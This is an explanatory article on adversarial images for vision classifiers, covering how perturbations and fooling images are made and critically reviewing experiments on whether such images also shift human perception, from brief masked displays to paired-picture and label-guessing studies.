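# Images that fool both people and machine vision

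## What it means for one image to fool a person and a machine

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In machine vision, it is usually a photograph with a faint pattern of pixel changes, called a perturbation, added to it. The perturbation may cause an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to switch its answer from "panda" to "gibbon", while most people would call the two versions the same picture. Experiments since 2018 have found that some adversarial images also shift what people report, although researchers had assumed for some years that people were immune. Researchers disagree about whether this points to a weakness that biological and artificial vision share or only to a partial likeness between them.

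One picture did much to bring the question to public attention. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered a photograph of a cat so that classifiers would label it a dog. The result looks oddly like a dog to people too, and MIT Technology Review (2018) presented the pair of photos as the first to fool both people and computer vision. The picture is not typical, because Elsayed and colleagues chose a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. They also left it out of their experiment, where the typical image did not fool anyone who had time to look. Volunteers in the experiment saw a less striking image of a cat or a dog, with noticeable but modest changes, for less than a tenth of a second and then pressed one of two buttons.

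### How an attacker finds the perturbation

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in all, each normally between 0 and 255. A neural network passes these through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps to produce one score per category. The last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With two categories and scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the cat gets e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, and the dog about 12%. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, many of them single breeds or species, so Elsayed and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the dog breeds to get one probability for "dog".

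Every pixel value has some influence on these probabilities. The gradient is the list of those influences: it gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers, the direction and strength with which a small increase would move the output. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights while the pictures stay fixed. An attacker does the reverse, and adjusts the picture while the weights stay fixed. In a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong category, the problem is to

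minimise −log P(target | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original image, δ the perturbation and ε the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker allows. The negative logarithm works as a penalty. It is 4.6 when the classifier puts the target at 1% and 0.01 when it puts it at 99%. An untargeted attack only drives down the probability of the correct category and leaves open which wrong answer takes its place.

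Elsayed and colleagues solved the problem by gradient descent, which works in small steps. At each step, they moved every pixel value by 2 levels in whichever direction lowered the penalty, then brought any value more than ε from its starting point back within that limit. With ε set to 32, a value that started at 120 could end anywhere between 88 and 152.

"Size" here has two common meanings. The L-infinity measure is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 measure is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image of just three values and a perturbation of (+2, −2, +1), L-infinity is 2 and L2 is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. A perturbation of (0, 0, +3) has the same L2 length but an L-infinity size of 3. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows why the choice matters, using handwritten digits with ink values between 0 and 1. Random noise that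 left a 4 recognizable as a 4 had an L2 length of 4.8, while a 4 and a 9 from the same collection were only 2.83 apart. An L2 budget large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. The L-infinity measure correctly ranks the noise (0.3) as smaller than the difference between the digits (1.0), because it prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels. Papers that scale pixels from 0 to 1 write the budget as a fraction, so 8/255 means eight levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

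According to Goodfellow, a budget is meant to keep the change small enough that the original photograph's label still holds, so that people don't have to label every altered image. It does not guarantee that the change will be invisible. He adds that an adversarial example need not involve a small change, and that it can still count as one if it fails to fool its target. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) had compared such inputs to "optical illusions for machines". Usage still varies. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of medical scans, notes that many applications also require that people notice nothing. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if the definition included this requirement, no image could be an adversarial example for a person, because a changed answer means a changed perception.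 They count any answer that differs from the human label of the clean photograph as a mistake, a convention open to dispute.

### Discovery, and the belief that people are immune

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces the first work on attacking learning systems to 2004. Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks on neural networks in 2013. Late that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, along with the result that caught the attention of deep-learning researchers. They looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that would produce a chosen label, and for every network and every sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. With such changes, they got a set of unrelated photographs all labelled "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. Noise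 heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a network right on 51% of them, while far fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up. In a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε × m × n. With ε and m both at 0.01, the sum rises by 0.01 for a hundred inputs and by about 15 for 150,528 inputs. The paper argues that modern networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur in them. This reasoning led to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel by ε according to the sign of its gradient. The attack made a network classify the panda as a gibbon. On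 handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The early papers described the changes to the images as imperceptible or indistinguishable to the human eye, and researchers seem to have taken this to mean that the images had no effect on human perception. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reported that this was the prevailing view and that nobody had tested it thoroughly.

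The main defence that came out of this work is adversarial training. The formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) nests two problems. The inner one is to find the perturbation within the budget that most increases the network's error, and the outer one is to adjust the weights to reduce the error on that worst case. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the 89.4% error rate to 17.9%. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers estimate it with a set of strong attacks, so a better attack could still lower the estimate. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard classifier, trained without this defence, that is right on 94.78% of small test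 photographs but has a robust accuracy of 0%. One of the robust classifiers in Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, scores 79.7% on clean ImageNet pictures and 62.3% under attack with a budget of 4/255. That is a large gain, but Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision after a decade of work. Adversarial training also constrains a network's answers only on pictures very close to natural images.

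### Why only transfer reaches a human viewer

Gradient descent on the pixels requires the network's weights. An attack with full knowledge of the system is called a white-box attack, and one without it is called a black-box attack, though Goodfellow complains that authors use "black-box" for very different degrees of access. Black-box attacks usually rely on transfer, which means the attacker makes the image using their own system and counts on it to fool the target system too.

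Szegedy and colleagues saw this transfer in their first experiments, though it was uneven. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in a network with two layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused none. Digits altered to fool the smaller network caused 6.6% errors in the larger one. Attackers can improve their odds by fooling several networks at once. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, a fifth network, not used to make the images, had an accuracy between 0% and 6% on images made to fool the other four. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) showed that transfer also occurs between quite different learning methods and to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

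Nobody can compute gradients through a brain. Trial and error is possible in principle, since a person can look at a picture and answer, but it would take too many trials to be practical. One gradient-free search that Reznik and colleagues ran against classifiers tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, so a single finished image could take 11,000 evaluations. An experimenter could instead fit a network to a person's answers, or to recordings from neurons, and attack the network. This would still rely on the image transferring from a model to a person, though the model would be a better stand-in.

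The comparison between people and machines is uneven because the attack is tailored to the machine and only then tried on people. A fairer comparison is between people and another network that the attacker did not use. Even if one image fails to fool people, another of the same kind might still do so. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that biological visual systems may have adversarial weaknesses of their own, which stay hidden because experimenters cannot easily target an individual observer.

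### How experimenters measure an effect on people

People who have unlimited time and can give any answer will call an altered picture of a cat a cat. To detect weaker effects, most experiments use forced choice, in which the viewer must pick one of the offered answers. Random guessing picks a given answer 50% of the time with two options, and 1/*k* of the time with *k* equally likely options. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes a version in which participants see two nearly identical pictures of a vase of flowers, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and are asked which looks more like a cat. Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, but picking the cat-altered picture reliably more than 50% of the time would still show that something in the picture had influenced them. Forced choice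 gives viewers no way to report that they see neither a cat nor a truck, or that they see some third thing.

A second tool is the brief masked display. Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. Short exposure makes people err even on clean photographs, so a small additional effect from altering the image becomes measurable. It also leaves the brain less time to send feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones, and the classifiers in that study had no such feedback. Results under these conditions may not hold for ordinary looking.

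Any added pattern degrades a photograph a little, and degraded photographs produce more errors, so experimenters need control images. A common choice is to flip the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This preserves the sizes and overall statistics of the pixel changes, but they no longer line up with the object. Elsayed and colleagues tested both versions on two classifiers they had not used to create the perturbations. The upright perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed at most about 1.5% of the answers. If people make more errors on the upright version, loss of image quality alone is a less likely explanation, but it remains possible because the upright pattern may happen to cover the parts of the picture that viewers need.

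A model's predictions of people's answers are measured against the human noise ceiling, the highest score a model could reach given that people disagree with one another. Reznik and colleagues estimated this ceiling by having ten people judge each image. For a lower bound, they predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. For an upper bound, they used the majority of all ten, with half a point for a tie. If eight people say "frog" and two say "lion", both methods predict eight of the ten answers. If people split evenly, the lower bound is 0%, because leaving a person out always tips the majority against that person's answer, and the upper bound is 50%. Across all their images, the bounds were 85.9% and 88.1%. A model that agrees with people on 70% of such trials is therefore about 16 points below the lower bound of the ceiling, although it is 30 points below a perfect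 score.

### Three claims

Reports that an image "fools humans too" can mean that the perturbation affects people's judgments at all, that it shifts them in the same direction as the machine's, or that it does so for the same reason. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The easiest thing to show is that altering a photograph has some effect. Lower accuracy on the altered photograph than on the clean one is enough to show this, but a smudge on the lens might also lower accuracy.

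To count as fooled in a particular direction, people have to give answers that follow the attacker's target. Suppose the picture shows an aeroplane, the perturbation pushes it towards "dog", and the viewer may answer only "cat" or "dog". Blur alone gives the viewer no reason to prefer "dog". If people lean towards the target across many pictures, with the targets balanced, that is evidence that the perturbation carries some dog-like information that people can use. The lean may be very small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a perturbation budget of 2 levels, in which people chose the target on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not used.

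The third claim is much harder to establish, and agreement in direction is not enough. Ford and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that any classifier, human or machine, that is imperfect on ordinary noisy images must have adversarial examples. If they are right, the fact that people can be fooled is weak evidence that people and networks are alike, since, as Veerabadran and colleagues note, the two need not have the same adversarial examples. Even when they do share examples, a person and a network might both respond to a strengthened edge and have little else in common. Reznik and colleagues make a similar point about robust classifiers, arguing that transfer to people can come from a partial correspondence between the two systems and does not establish that they draw the boundaries between categories in the same place.

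## Small changes made with standard classifiers and shown to people

Most of the evidence that ordinary adversarial perturbations affect people comes from two linked studies. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed volunteers altered photographs too briefly for careful inspection. In 2023, Veerabadran and ten colleagues, including all seven members of the 2018 team, removed the time limit and made the perturbations much smaller.

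Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper uses the same data as the 2018 study, as the paper's note on data availability confirms, so it is not a replication. Both report 38 participants, of whom 35 judged cats and dogs, 24 judged spiders and snakes, and 32 judged broccoli and cabbage. The brief-display result therefore still rests on one group of 38 people, whom the researchers recruited from their own institute but from outside their projects.

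### An attack on ten networks at once

To improve the chance of transfer, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks together. All ten were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and all had learned from ImageNet. The attack combined their outputs into a single probability for each category by taking a geometric mean:

P(y | x) ∝ exp( (1/10) × Σ log Pₖ(y | x) ),

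where Pₖ is the probability that network *k* gives to category y for image x. Suppose that there were only two networks and two categories, and that one network put "dog" at 90% and the other at 1%. An ordinary average would be 45.5%. The geometric mean, rescaled so that "cat" and "dog" add up to 100%, is about 23%. A low probability from a single network can therefore drag the combined figure down a long way, and the attacker has a strong reason to win over every network.

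The researchers also selected the results, using a picture in the main test only if it fooled all ten networks. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), gives the success rates on two further networks for each pair of categories. One of these, a ResNet, classified 87% of the altered cat and dog pictures as the attacker's target, along with 85% of the spider and snake pictures but only 57% of the vegetable pictures. The earlier version also shows one cat photograph after attacks on increasing numbers of networks. The researchers thought the cat looked more like a dog as the number rose, which encouraged them to expect the attacks to transfer to people, but they did not test this impression on viewers.

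Elsayed and colleagues also put a "retinal layer" in front of each network to bring it closer to the human eye. A person sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network normally receives a picture that is equally sharp everywhere. The layer therefore blurred each part of the picture according to its angle from the centre of gaze. Without the blur, an attack might have put much of its allowed change into fine patterns near the border that a viewer looking at the middle could not see. The angle is arctan(*r*/*d*), where *r* is the distance from the centre of the picture and *d* the distance from the viewer to the screen. The volunteers sat 61 cm away from pictures 15.24 cm wide, so the middle of each side was about 7 degrees from the centre. The researchers based the amount of blur at each angle on measurements of macaque vision. The attack could take the blur into account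 because gradients can pass through it.

The retinal layer mattered less than its role in the original argument suggests. Veerabadran and colleagues kept it for their next three experiments but could not detect a reliably strong increase in its effect on people.

### Pictures shown for about a fifteenth of a second

Each session used one pair of categories. The researchers first compressed the pixel values into the range from 40 to 215, so that even a change of 40 levels would stay within the scale. They also removed photographs that people could sort by colour or brightness alone, notably dogs on large green lawns, because almost all the lawn pictures showed dogs. After practice with long displays and feedback, each volunteer completed between 140 and 950 trials.

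On most trials, one of the two answers was correct. The volunteer saw a clean photograph, a photograph with a perturbation towards the other category in the pair, or a photograph with its perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped version controlled for loss of image quality. Perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 32 levels out of 255.

In the "false" condition, neither answer was correct; viewers had to call the aeroplane a cat or a dog, for example. The budget here was 40 levels, and a picture had to fool at least seven of the ten networks. Half of the pictures were altered towards each answer, so a volunteer who favoured the "dog" button would match the target half the time.

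People chose the attacker's target significantly more than half the time with all three pairs. This bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. The attack was also least successful with the vegetables on the two further networks, but with only three pairs, the match could easily be a coincidence. Volunteers answered faster where the bias was stronger, both between pairs and within them, and Elsayed and colleagues took this as a sign of greater confidence.

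When the correct answer was available, people were less accurate on the altered photographs than on either the clean ones or those with flipped perturbations. The difference between altered photographs and those with flipped perturbations was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05), the pair with the fewest viewers. Four of the six people who saw one altered spider called it a snake, compared with one of the four who saw the clean photograph, but those groups are too small to establish much about a single picture.

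A later analysis by Veerabadran and colleagues shows the size of the effect more clearly. Across the three pairs, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The test seems to treat the 91 combinations of person and category pair as independent, but they came from only 38 people, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

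### Whether the perturbation hid the object

The perturbation might have caused these errors by covering the parts of the picture that viewers needed. Elsayed and colleagues informally noticed that some changes to their images strengthened edges or altered textures, which might add signs of the wrong category. Other changes broke up existing edges, which would remove signs of the right one. A flipped perturbation would rarely fall on the same edges, so the flipped control cannot show which of these effects caused the errors.

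Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by running the cat and dog task online with 50 new participants and no time limit. People misjudged 13.5% of the pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% of the controls. This gap of 4.6 points is within the range of 4 to 9 points from the brief displays, though it should have disappeared if the perturbations affected only hurried vision. The two experiments used different people in different settings, so we can't simply subtract one gap from the other, but Veerabadran and colleagues concede that covered detail may explain some of the original effect.

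Covered detail explains the "false" condition much less well, since hiding part of an aeroplane does not make it look more like a dog than a cat. That condition is therefore the better evidence from 2018 that perturbations push people's choices in a particular direction. Its two weaknesses are that the budget of 40 levels was far above what an attacker needs against an undefended network, and that the volunteers had very little time to look.

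### Paired pictures with no time limit

The later experiments removed both features. Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, such as the vase altered towards "cat" and towards "truck", and left them on the screen until the participant answered. Participants could not choose based on the object in the photograph, since it was the same in both versions, so even a small influence from the perturbations might show in their answers.

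The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. The attack used six networks. It also had to work under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, reductions to as little as half size, and sideways or vertical shifts, because online participants have different screens and sit at different distances. Experiments 2, 3 and 4 had 389, 396 and 389 participants, with roughly 100 for each target category or pair of categories. Each person completed 104 trials, eight of which had an obvious answer, such as a choice between an unaltered cat and an unaltered dog. The researchers discarded the data of people who failed these eight.

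| Experiment | The two versions of the photograph | Example question | People choosing the predicted version | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat altered to raise the networks' "cat" score, and the same cat altered to lower it | Which is more cat-like? | 53–55% | One perturbation sharpens the cat and the other blurs it |
| 3 | A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation flipped left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 55–57% | People choose the version that looks more distorted |
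| 4 | A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and the same photograph altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (In other blocks: which is more truck-like?) | 55–57% | People interpret an odd question in different ways |

The percentages are 95% confidence intervals for the average across all four budgets, and pure guessing would give 50%.

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural one, since one cat can look more typical than another. But a perturbation may make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. Experiment 3 addresses this by using the same perturbation in both pictures and flipping it left to right in one of them. This is a stricter control than the upside-down version from 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually have more in common than the top and bottom.

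Even so, a perturbation can be more noticeable when it lines up with the picture, and a separate test found that people saw the unflipped version as more distorted. If people had taken "more cat-like" to mean "stranger", they would have produced the predicted result without perceiving anything cat-like. However, Veerabadran and colleagues report that the choices in Experiment 3 did not follow perceived distortion.

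Experiment 4 gives a more direct answer, because the predicted choice changes with the question while the pictures stay the same. For example, one version of an omelette photograph is altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". A participant who always picks the more distorted version, or the sharper or prettier one, will match the prediction on one question and miss it on the other, and so score 50%. To score higher, the participant has to use something in the pictures that is relevant to the question.

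Which omelette looks more like a cat is a strange question, and participants may have understood it in different ways. They also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, so some may have tried to guess what a machine would choose. But confusion would mostly pull the results towards 50%, and people guessing the machine's choice would still need some visible clue as to which omelette was which. The strangeness of the task therefore makes it harder to apply the result to everyday perception, but casts less doubt on the result itself.

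People favoured the predicted version in all twelve combinations of experiment and target, and this preference grew with the budget. Further checks of Experiment 4 found no sign that a few unusual pictures drove the average, or that people were more sensitive to the more noticeable perturbations. When people classified a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16.

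### What choosing the predicted picture 52% of the time means

The figures of 52% for people and 85.3% for a network come from Experiment 4 at the smallest budget, 2 levels. The human figure was reliably above chance, by 2 points. The network's was 35.3 points above chance, nearly 18 times as much.

If the perturbation decides the answer on a share *q* of trials and the person guesses at random on the rest, the person makes the predicted choice *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 of the time. A rate of 52% then corresponds to *q* = 0.04, or one trial in 25. The same calculation for the network gives about 71% of trials. Real participants may not work this way, and a very slight influence on every trial would produce 52% too. Lapses of attention also lower the rate, since a person who is not looking at the pictures will score 50%.

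A bias this small is nearly undetectable in a single viewer. If each participant's 96 ordinary trials were split evenly between the four budgets, 24 used the smallest. Over those 24 trials, someone with a true rate of 52% would make the predicted choice 12.5 times on average, compared with 12 for someone guessing. Chance alone typically shifts such a score by two or three trials in either direction. Distinguishing this person from a guesser by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) would take about 4,900 trials.

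Participants varied in how far they leaned toward the predicted answer. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.18, meaning the average lean was 0.18 times the spread of participants' scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 57% of participants would have been above the halfway mark and 43% below it. Many participants therefore went against the prediction at this budget, mostly by chance. Elsayed and Mozer note that people often use perceptual signals too weak to give them any confidence or awareness.

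In a large group, luck averages out. If a million people each made one such choice, about 520,000 would pick the predicted picture. If they were only guessing, the number would rarely differ from 500,000 by more than 1,000, so the effect would be easy to detect. Veerabadran and colleagues make this point about populations when they warn that someone might use such images to influence people, though they did not test any practical use.

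The calculation assumes that everyone is choosing between two otherwise equal options. If only one person in a hundred were undecided and the perturbation had no effect on the rest, it would shift about 200 answers in a million. The experiments were designed to make everyone undecided, so they don't measure how often people are undecided outside the laboratory.

### Agreement on particular images

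People can lean in the predicted direction on average without responding most strongly to the same images as networks do, so Veerabadran and colleagues compared each image's effect on people with its effect on a network that had not helped to make it. They used Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4.

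These correlations are weak. Judging roughly by their squares, about 2%, 8% and 3% of the variation in one ranking goes with variation in the other. All three are still very unlikely to be due to chance, because each experiment used 1,536 images.

The correlations could understate or overstate how closely people and the network agree. Each image received only about 24 judgments on average, so its measured effect on people would vary by around 10 percentage points by chance alone, more than the average effect. Even a perfect model of human vision would have trouble predicting scores that noisy, so the real agreement may be closer than the correlations suggest. However, the 1,536 images appear to include all four budgets. A larger budget had more effect on people and presumably on the network too, which could create some correlation even if the two responded to quite different features. A stricter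 test would compare images with the same budget and judge the correlation against the human noise ceiling.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

Convolutional networks owe part of their design to research on the visual cortex, which might explain why perturbations made with them affect people. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this idea by making images with a self-attention network, a design that came from language processing and was not modelled on the visual system. This kind of network divides a picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every stage, however far apart they are.

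The researchers built a pair of convolutional networks and a pair of self-attention networks, with the same training data and nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%, respectively). They then repeated Experiment 4 with images made using each pair. People chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time with the convolutional images and 52.5% with the self-attention images. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.062). Both effects were smaller than in the original Experiment 4, perhaps because each attack used two networks instead of six.

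In Experiment 5, 396 people compared pairs of images. Each pair showed the same photograph altered towards the same category, once by each kind of network, with a budget of 16. When asked which version looked more like the target category, people chose the self-attention image at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points above an even split.

The researchers suggest that the self-attention images contained more information about shape. In a test with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the self-attention networks showed a somewhat stronger preference for shape than the convolutional ones (46.9% against 41.7%). Their perturbations also seemed to follow the outlines in the photograph more closely. To measure this, the researchers smoothed each perturbation with a filter that preserves strong edges, ran a standard edge detector over the result and counted the pieces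 of edge, finding more in the self-attention perturbations. People also tended to prefer the image in each pair with more edges in its perturbation, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edge count explains little of their choices.

Experiment 5 is less conclusive than its large effect suggests. Both pictures had the same target, so the researchers could not reverse the question as they had in Experiment 4. Participants who simply preferred pictures with more visible structure would also have favoured the self-attention images. The two sets did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but edges can stand out without changing either. The repeat of Experiment 4 controls better for such preferences and found no reliable difference between the two kinds of network.

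Images made with either kind of network shifted people's choices, so a network does not need the broad layout of the visual cortex to produce the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

### Tests by other researchers

No independent group appears to have repeated the brief-display experiment or the paired-picture experiments by late 2026. In *Author Correction*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2024) fixed the 2023 study's image credits and added missing references, but left the results unchanged.

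Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran the nearest independent test in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered photographs with a standard ResNet-50, showed each one for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and asked people which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. The changes hardly disrupted people's answers, and those aimed at a particular animal did not make people choose it more often. Changes made with robust classifiers had far larger effects under the same size limits.

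The size of the perturbations does not explain the difference. Gaziv and colleagues used L2 budgets of up to 30. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a perturbation of 30 spread evenly over 150,528 values would change each by 30/√150,528, or 0.077, which is about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. This is more than the largest budget in the paired-picture experiments.

The task is a more likely reason. A person who sees a slightly altered picture of a dog and finds "dog" on the list doesn't need weaker clues. The paired pictures and the "false" condition removed that answer. If so, the studies agree that perturbations from standard classifiers can influence a choice that the object in the picture leaves open, but seldom override the object itself. However, the attacks also differed. Gaziv and colleagues made their images with a single network, while the other researchers attacked six or ten networks together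 to improve transfer. Showing people the single-network images in pairs, with the question reversed between blocks, would help separate the two explanations.

One later paper seems to conflict with these findings. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) contrasts its results with those of Elsayed and colleagues and reports that images from common attacks fool people even without the time pressure of the 2018 experiment. It focuses on the problem that some altered images no longer look like their original label to people, so a network may be marked wrong for giving the same answer as a person. The study did not repeat the 2018 comparison with flipped perturbations or the choice between two wrong answers.

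## Images made to fool machines alone, and how people label them

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, partly in the hope that their images would also fool people. Most adversarial images are made only to fool a machine, and some don't even start from a photograph. If people still tend to give such an image the machine's label, it isn't because the image was designed to fool people too.

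The best-known examples are fooling images, patterns with no evident object that a classifier labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced thousands of them for *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) and called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but did not test this on people. Two groups of psychologists later tested it and drew nearly opposite conclusions from largely the same data.

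### How fooling images evolve

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients, and no person judged the images as they evolved. The algorithm keeps one "champion" image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. At each step, it copies a champion, makes random changes to the copy and runs the result through AlexNet, a convolutional classifier. If the new image scores higher in any category than that category's champion, it replaces that champion.

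The kind of image that evolves depends on how the algorithm stores it. Direct encoding stores a separate number for every pixel value. The numbers start out random, and each initially has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation. The resulting images look like television static. Indirect encoding stores a small network that takes a pixel's position (*x*, *y*) and returns its colour. If the network passes *x* through a bell curve, the left and right halves mirror each other, and if it passes *y* through a sine wave, the pattern repeats from top to bottom. A single mutation can alter the whole picture, so these images have stripes, curves and repeated shapes.

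Direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, its median confidence across the 1,000 categories was about 22%, although it reached 99% for 45 of them. Indirect encoding raised the median to 88% in 5,000 generations.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, and noticed that many of their images shared features with the target category. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Their explanation is that evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a category from the other 999, and these may be far from a whole object. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated element slightly lowered AlexNet's confidence in the label.

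The images also transferred to some networks better than others. A second copy of AlexNet, trained from a different random start, gave the same top label to about 64% of them. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, the top labels matched for 17% of images in one direction and 21% in the other. So when a person disagrees with AlexNet's label for a fooling image, GoogLeNet would usually give a different label too.

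Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with fooling images added to the training data as a separate category. Fifteen rounds of this did not protect the digit classifier from new fooling images, but a single round cut the ImageNet network's median confidence in them from 88% to 12%.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. They then asked participants to "think like a machine" and guess its answer. In the simplest version, participants saw one of 48 indirectly encoded fooling images with two labels, the machine's own and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. Participants picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

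A person might do this by noticing that a golden blob is closer in colour to a bagel than to a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the machine's second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". They also ran two versions with all 48 labels on the screen. One kept the instruction to guess the machine's answer, while the other asked, "What is this?"

The remaining experiments used four other sets of images:

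- eight directly encoded images, from which participants picked the best match for a label such as "robin", with five photographs of robins to help them
- handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, for which participants had to say which wrong digit the machine had seen
- photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, which changed a network's answer from, say, "subway train" to "milk can"
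- computer models of objects, such as an orange whose surface texture made a network call it a power drill from several angles

The table compares two summaries of the answers. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people matched the machine on average.

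| Images | What people chose between | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirectly encoded | Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Indirectly encoded | Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Indirectly encoded | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Indirectly encoded | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
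| Directly encoded | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch | Machine's label and a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | Machine's label and a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Average agreement was above chance in every experiment. The two versions with 48 labels gave almost the same result, so people did not need to reason about a machine to choose the same label.

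People's agreement with the machine means less when the machine was partly right. Zhou and Firestone mention that the patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target, and someone who finds a tiny milk can in the corner of a photograph has not really been fooled. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that also reanalyses the data, argues more generally that an image resembling its label shows only that the network has learned what the object looks like. It adds that people were told in the digit task that the machine was wrong, so they may have worked out why it made the mistake without being inclined to make it themselves.

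The same post wrongly attributes the fooling images to users of PicBreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. Nguyen and colleagues include PicBreeder images only to show that indirect encoding can produce recognisable pictures.

### How 90% and 10% describe the same answers

In the experiments with 48 labels, a person who guesses matches the machine on one image out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this count, 142 of 161 people (88%) agreed with the machine at above-chance rates in one version, and 156 of 174 (90%) did in the other. Yet the average person matched it on fewer than five images, and Dujmović and colleagues found that none of the 335 participants matched it on half or more of the images.

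They also worked out how blindfolded participants would have scored. For someone who picks labels at random, the probability of exactly *k* matches is

P(*k*) = C(48, *k*) × (1/48)^*k* × (47/48)^(48 − *k*),

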